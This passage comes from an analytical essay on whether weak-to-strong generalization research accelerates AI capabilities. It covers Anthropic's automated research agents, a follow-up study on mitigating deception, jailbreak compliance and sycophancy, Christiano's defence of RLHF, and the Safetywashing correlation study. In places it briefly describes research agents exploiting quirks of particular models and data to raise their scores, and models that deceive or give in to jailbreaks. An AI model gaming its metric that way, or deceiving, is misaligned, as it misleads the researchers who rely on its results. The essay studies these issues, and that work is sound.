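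(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.46

The weak label has moved the strong model towards A, but not enough for it to prefer A. If the supervisor were much more reliable on such examples, choosing A 90% of the time when A is better and 10% when it isn't, the probability that A is better would be 0.79. If its choices carried no information, the probability would stay at 0.3.

This is close to older methods that clean up unreliable labels before training, but it works as a weak-to-strong method because it uses the strong model's own predictions. A simpler method also did well, with a PGR of 0.68. It trained the student first on the half of the examples where the weak supervisor was most confident, then more gently on all of them. The human researchers had tuned several methods, including training on the confident labels alone, without getting past 0.23. So some of the gains came from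 modest changes to known techniques, which firms could probably have found with the same search effort.

### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best version improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method this was. In the news post, Anthropic calls it the agents' "most effective method". In the technical post, Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as the EM-based method above, which they call one of the top-performing ideas and list at 0.78. The agents' record was 0.97, and another method in that post reached 0.93. Press coverage followed the news post. For example, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the "best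 method" had failed to transfer.

The technical account is more specific and so is more likely to be right. If it is, the production test is weaker evidence than the coverage suggested, because the researchers may not have tested the agents' best method in production. Both accounts agree that they tested only one idea. The researchers' explanation of the failure also fits the EM-based method, which depends on the strong model having a clear opinion in step 1. On the production data, Claude Sonnet 4's base model barely leaned either way. The researchers had asked it to answer with a single letter, A or B, and suspect that letting it reason first would have helped.

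Even so, this is the most direct published test of whether a new weak-to-strong method improves a leading developer's model, and the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Anthropic attributes this to the agents' tendency to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. A firm hoping for a quick gain from the published methods would have to repeat much of the search on its own models, using correct labels.

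### Would a general solution serve capabilities research too?

The researchers hope agents will find a weak-to-strong method that works across many domains. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say such a method would let agents work on problems whose results nobody can score automatically. Anthropic suggests that developers could use it to train agents on "fuzzier" work, such as deciding the scope of a research project, and that those agents could then take on alignment problems that are hard to grade. The company says alignment research, "unlike capabilities research", often involves such problems.

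This argument has some merit. Much capabilities research aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score or the cost of a training run, and agents can already work on such problems. If a lack of good scores holds back alignment research, a method that works without them removes an obstacle that matters more to alignment than to capabilities.

A general weak-to-strong method could speed up capabilities research as much as alignment research, even if alignment has far more work that is hard to grade. Suppose agents can already do 80% of the work in capabilities research and 30% of the work in alignment research, and that the work they do takes almost no time. Capabilities research then runs at 5 times its old speed, and alignment research at about 1.4 times. If the method lets agents take over half of the remaining work in each field, those figures rise to 10 and about 2.9, so both fields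 double in speed. Capabilities research had less hard-to-grade work left, but each piece of it was a larger share of what was still slowing the field down.

Alignment would gain more than capabilities research if the method worked better on alignment's hard problems, or if something other than judgement were holding capabilities research back. The second condition is plausible, since large training runs need computing power and calendar time however good the judgement behind them. The first condition is doubtful, because Anthropic's own example, scoping a research project, is a skill any research team would want, and Canavan and colleagues found label-free methods weak on a task that matters especially for safety. Firms also want models that do well at fuzzy work for customers, such as planning or giving advice, and a general method would improve that work whether or not it helped research.

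Another difficulty with the proposal is that agents would develop the method on tasks with correct answers, but developers would then rely on it for tasks without them. The fall from 0.94 on maths to 0.47 on code, which also has correct answers, is a reason to doubt that the method will transfer reliably.

The project could also speed up capabilities research even if the weak-to-strong methods never transfer. Its agents improved a score, PGR, and other researchers could have agents improve a different score instead. In his newsletter, *Import AI 454*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the result as "a very early sign that AI research itself could be automated". The researchers published their code and their advice on running the agents, and most of that advice would apply to any problem with a clear measure of success. Developers were already trying to automate research, though, so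 the project probably sped this up very little.

### Aiming the agents at alignment failures

In a follow-up study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to improve safety scores instead of PGR. The agents worked on ten problems, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Each problem had a small open model that showed it and three to five benchmarks that measured it. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and in each attempt they could train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

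The score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that a method closes. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 40%, 40% and 10% of the distance on three benchmarks scores about 25%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. They rejected methods that clearly lowered the model's general ability on tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions.

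For all ten problems, the top method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On the seven problems the researchers covered, the agents' best methods scored higher. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, so some of the lead comes from luck and extra attempts.

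The study had no weak supervisor, so it isn't strictly weak-to-strong training. Its rules banned training data from the agents or any stronger model, and about three quarters of the methods trained the model on its own outputs. The study is useful here because it measured safety and general ability together, which Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend and most weak-to-strong papers don't do.

The methods largely preserved general ability, but the check for this was loose. It rejected a method only if the drop in score was larger than the measurement uncertainty, which was roughly 11 to 13 points at these sample sizes. Scores on the instruction-following test fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop on its own could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The methods therefore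 very probably did make the models worse at following instructions. This is reassuring on the question of speeding up AI, because methods that make a model safer but slightly worse at following instructions contribute little to capabilities research and are less attractive to firms.

In an experiment closer to the original weak-to-strong problem, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

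If this holds up, alignment training could become much cheaper. That would help safety, but a firm that finishes its alignment work in days instead of months can also release its next model sooner. The gap between the two models was small, so the experiment is weak evidence about supervising a much stronger model. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities as models take on longer tasks, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, whereas some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days.

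### How much research AI already does

These projects are a small part of the research that Anthropic has handed to AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. The exact share is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

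Progress doesn't speed up in direct proportion to the share of work that AI leads. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that it did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Weak-to-strong research therefore can't have caused a dramatic acceleration yet, but it could contribute to a later one.

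Weak-to-strong research is most likely to speed up AI capabilities by making AI's work easier to check. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company as Claude writes more of the code. Burns and colleagues used almost the same problem, code that people can't reliably judge, to explain why weak-to-strong research was needed for safety. A method that trained models to judge such code well would help people catch dangerous mistakes and would also remove Anthropic's review bottleneck. The agents' best method recovered less than half of the gap on code, so it would not yet do either job well.

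## Indirect evidence: the record of RLHF and the overlap of safety and capability scores

Weak-to-strong research is less than three years old, too young to have much of a record in commercial products. RLHF, which has a longer record, also began as alignment research and became a standard part of commercial assistants, so it is the closest precedent for a weak-to-strong method that succeeds.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

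In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train AI systems on goals too complex to write down as a score. They had people compare pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, then used these preferences to train it to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to train a complex new behaviour. The paper presents the method as a way to make human oversight practical by reducing the time it takes. This also reduced the human time needed for training, so the method was useful for capabilities from the start.

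Moving RLHF to language models took years. A prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger OpenAI team under Geoffrey Irving finished its first language-model project in 2019, and a follow-up made the method look ready for products. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) then applied RLHF to GPT-3, using prompts that customers had sent to earlier models. The resulting InstructGPT models had GPT-3's architecture and differed only in their fine-tuning on human data. Human raters found that they followed explicit instructions more reliably than GPT-3. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, more than five years after the first paper.

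### Christiano's estimate of the speed-up

Christiano (2023) defended his decision to work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published two months after ChatGPT's release. He was judging his own work, since he had helped invent the method and later led the OpenAI team that developed it.

He argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone has built the basic solution. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail in advanced systems. A working version let people study such failures. They could also use parts of it in more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

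In the replies, though, Christiano concedes that the early start achieved less than he had hoped. Most of the follow-up methods did not work well on GPT-3-level models and seem to have started working only later. He had expected debate to become interesting on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones it turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and used the time for something else.

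Christiano gives several reasons to think RLHF did little to speed up AI. He says that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that other quick fixes can deal with the obvious problems. RLHF matters more as models improve, but it also becomes more certain that someone would have developed it anyway. He also expects safety research in general to contribute only a small part of capabilities progress, because safety researchers are few, are not trying to speed AI up, and work in a field where each extra person adds less. He allows that the details of a particular case could overturn this.

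In a footnote that he added long afterwards, he "would wildly guess" that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. He thinks this may have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. The estimate includes his work on language models unrelated to RLHF and leaves out what everyone else at OpenAI contributed.

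### Whether holding back stores up a later jump

Christiano also argues that avoiding RLHF would have caused little lasting delay. This is the overhang argument applied to investment. Without RLHF, people would underestimate AI systems for longer, and when they found out what the systems could do, investment would rise faster and from a lower starting point.

He applies the same reasoning to the cost of training. He would prefer that the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. He doesn't explain why, but presumably a developer can multiply a $1 billion budget by ten more easily than a $10 billion one.

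The argument also depends on when safety work is most useful. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous, because only those systems will show realistic forms of deception and reward hacking. Suppose that avoiding RLHF delayed AI by four weeks in 2022 and that faster growth later recovered three of them. Safety researchers would gain four weeks when they had little to study and lose three later, when they had the most to study. Christiano concludes that such effects cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of slowing down.

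One commenter objected that it would be better if people agreed not to rush ahead later either. The commenter also doubted that superhuman AI would make alignment easier, since reckless developers could use the same tools. Christiano's argument does assume that nothing will restrain investment when people find out what AI can do. If governments or developers agreed on a limit, a delay would lead to a smaller jump.

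The argument fits weak-to-strong training less well than RLHF. The main overhang Christiano describes was in people's beliefs, and he thinks it would have closed with the release of GPT-4 at the latest, less than four months after ChatGPT. Developers and investors no longer underestimate AI as they did in 2022, so a new training method can't surprise them in the same way. It could only reduce the overhang in abilities that models have but developers haven't yet elicited. Anthropic's tests suggest that this overhang may be small for strong models, because the advantage of label-free training was smaller for Claude 4 Sonnet than for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

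### What critics said about RLHF

The most detailed objection came from a commenter whom Christiano identifies as Oliver. He argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and he credited RLHF with at least half of it. He also doubted that others were about to do the same work. He said that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (it was nearly two and a half years), and that the only other lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, much of whose staff had come from OpenAI.

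Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He pointed to two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had learned by imitating good answers, and text-davinci-003, which was also trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. The difference between them seemed modest to him, so he thought a ChatGPT trained only on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

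This comparison is weaker than it looks. Another commenter says text-davinci-002 seems to have been trained on the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest. If so, both models used human feedback, and the comparison tests only one way of using it. Someone who used the models most days says the larger improvement came between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Human ratings may explain part of that improvement, but text-davinci-002 also had a newer base model.

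Oliver also recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that people had earlier dismissed his worry. They argued that capabilities researchers would already be working on RLHF if it could remove an obstacle to selling AI. Defenders of weak-to-strong research can make the same argument, but if Oliver is right about RLHF, firms can overlook a valuable method for years.

Christiano answered that RLHF would "have got done later when it mattered", probably by John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Oliver replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, which fits the point *What just happened?* makes about OpenAI's most likely rivals.

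When they turned to numbers, the two were closer than their language suggested. Oliver put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with that. They still differed on what the money did:

- Christiano guessed that OpenAI could have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT.
- Oliver guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected more of the new money to go directly into building highly capable AI, and because ChatGPT had started a race between Microsoft and Google. If RLHF accounts for half of that, its share is four to eight weeks.

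Oliver later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after Reuters reported a UBS study estimating that it had 100 million monthly users two months after launch. All of these figures are guesses that nobody in the thread could check. Still, a harsh critic of the most successful alignment method estimated that it sped up AI capabilities by weeks or months, not years, and a less successful method should have a smaller effect.

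Christiano thought RLHF had done less harm than the decision by people motivated by safety to help train language models at all. That concern applies to weak-to-strong research to the extent that it brings skilled people into companies and gives them reasons to work on training methods. No study has measured this effect.

### How far the precedent fits

Weak-to-strong research has the same purpose as RLHF, and Leike worked on the founding papers of both. Christiano's defence of RLHF also comes close to covering weak-to-strong research. Eleven months before OpenAI named weak-to-strong generalization, he listed kinds of future work that excited him, including training AI to give more correct answers where people can't easily judge the results. One way to do this, he suggested, was to study how models generalise from areas where feedback exists. He expected improvements to RLHF to keep making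 AI more useful and so to face the same objections, but he tentatively thought the work would do more good than harm. He also warned that progress on RLHF isn't automatically progress on alignment, and that researchers should show how their work addresses important failures.

RLHF and weak-to-strong generalization differ most in maturity. In the spring of 2020, nearly three years after the 2017 RLHF paper, OpenAI had finished its first RLHF project with language models but had not yet published InstructGPT, and RLHF had no visible commercial effect. Weak-to-strong research is now about that old, so its lack of visible effect on products is weak evidence about the future. The disappointing result on Claude Sonnet 4 is also weak evidence, because RLHF's first test on language models was disappointing too.

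Weak-to-strong training is less likely to be adopted the way RLHF was. RLHF fixed a fault that every user could see, since base models needed careful prompting to do anything useful. Weak-to-strong training would mostly help on tasks where people can't judge the answers, and few customers notice that problem yet. Reward modelling is the part of RLHF where weak labels could most easily replace human ones, but it is also where they recovered the least performance in the 2023 experiments.

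RLHF and weak-to-strong training also use human labels differently. RLHF gave developers a reason to collect human comparisons that nobody had collected before, which added a cost and tended to favour firms that could pay it. Weak-to-strong training reduces the need for human labels, so it would help smaller developers more than RLHF did and improve the best models less.

Weak-to-strong research probably has a smaller counterfactual effect on capabilities than RLHF did. When OpenAI applied RLHF to language models, few other groups were doing similar work. By the time weak-to-strong research began, other groups had already published self-training methods that don't need correct answers.

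### Building a general capability score

The human preferences behind RLHF partly reflect capability, because people tend to prefer answers from more capable models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how far this kind of overlap extends across safety research. The term means presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

1. Collect the scores of many models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, common sense and reading. The main analysis used 26 chat models.
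2. Rescale each benchmark so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1, which stops benchmarks with widely spread scores from dominating.
3. Find the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. This technique is principal component analysis, and the weighted sum is each model's capabilities score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models.
4. Rank the models by capabilities score and again by a safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculate how well the rankings agree.

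The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. For n models whose two ranks differ by d, and with no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank A, B, C, D, E on capability and B, A, C, E, D on safety. Four models differ by one place between the two rankings, so Σd² is 4 and the Spearman correlation ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed ones −100%.

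The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% among the chat models. Ren and colleagues therefore regard a safety benchmark with a similar correlation as largely another capability benchmark, and count anything below 40% as low. They also compared safety scores with the computing power used in training, with similar results. The table shows some of their figures for chat models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
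|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which model's answers users prefer | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in oversight research | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81.2% | 83.1% |
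| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safety training | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they tested track capability. In the table, the benchmarks with high figures mostly test what a model knows or how good its answers are, and those with low or negative figures test how it behaves. Ren and colleagues suggest a similar distinction within ethics, but warn against trusting it without measurement.

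### Where weak-to-strong research falls in this scheme

*Safetywashing* includes no benchmark for weak-to-strong generalization and does not cite Burns and colleagues. The nearest category it covers is scalable oversight, represented by only two benchmarks, GPQA and QuALITY. Ren and colleagues conclude that many scalable oversight methods tend to be repackaged ways of improving general capability, and that researchers increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for work that raises mathematics scores.

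That conclusion goes further than the two figures support. GPQA and QuALITY are question-answering tests, so more capable models do better on them. Oversight researchers instead use the tests to measure how much more accurately a person judges answers with AI help than without it, and the correlation doesn't measure that difference.

The criticism does apply to the choice of tasks in weak-to-strong research, because most of the published results measure capability by this standard. GSM8K and MATH, the main tests in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, are two of the 12 benchmarks that define the capabilities score. Even the ethics tasks in the 2023 paper come from ETHICS, which has one of the highest correlations with that score in the table.

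PGR is harder to classify because it compares versions of the same strong model. Nobody seems to have calculated its correlation with capabilities, but the 2023 results suggest that the correlation would depend on the task, since PGR rose with student size on language tasks and fell in chess.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a post about the study by adamk, Ren and colleagues, recommends that safety researchers leave alone the problems that larger models will solve anyway. It builds on an idea from the history of AI, that methods which rely on growing computing power eventually overtake the rest. If so, weak-to-strong research on language tasks may be less needed than research on tasks like chess, where the problem gets worse as models grow.

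### Follow-ups and criticism

A commenter on the post, nostalgebraist, questioned the paper's use of "slope" alongside correlation without defining it. The underlying weakness is that ranking ignores the size of the differences between scores. If three models, in order of capability, score 70.1, 70.2 and 70.3 on a safety test, the correlation is 100%, but no developer could present such a tiny gain as progress.

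Later studies have found weaker links, mostly because they test how models act rather than what they know. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its Chatbot Arena rating. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, describes progress in capability and safety as only partially correlated. It also notes that safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvements in capability would predict.

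*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audits safety benchmarks for agents and shows how much such figures depend on which models researchers include. The correlation between capability and misalignment was −0.45 across the original 21 models, 0.07 among 19 models added later, and −0.16 across all 40. Within single companies, the correlations between capability and safety varied in sign and averaged near zero, while models of similar capability from different companies differed in safety. So a company's training choices seem to affect safety a good deal. The original study used open models available by mid-2024, so its exact figures may not hold for today's models.

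### Why the correlations do not show what caused the gains

Ren and colleagues' correlation compares 26 different models, ranging from 0.5 billion parameters to well over 100 billion, and most of the differences in capability among them came from how much computing power was used in training. The study therefore shows that larger models also score higher on certain safety tests. To show that a research programme made models more capable, one would have to apply its methods to one of two identical models and compare the two. Even that comparison would not show whether other researchers would have found the methods at the same time.

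The study itself contains a good example of how misleading the comparison across models can be. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, adds a calibration error to a term that depends on accuracy, and lower is better:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and claims 90% confidence in every answer. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. The first term is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and the second depends only on accuracy. A safety researcher who gets the model to claim 70% instead lowers the score to 0.21 without changing any answers. A second model that is right 90% of the time but claims 70% confidence has a much better score, 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, even though its confidence is as far off as the first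 model's was. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, yet the researcher in this example made a real improvement in calibration that added nothing to capability.

A high correlation therefore doesn't show that work on a benchmark is capabilities research in disguise, and a low one doesn't rule out that the work speeds up capabilities. Resistance to jailbreaks had no positive correlation with capability, so Ren and colleagues would count a method that improves it as distinct safety progress. But Oliver argued that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was stopping them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers the control they needed to sell one. If he is right, a method can leave every capability score unchanged and still bring in investment that pays for more capable models.
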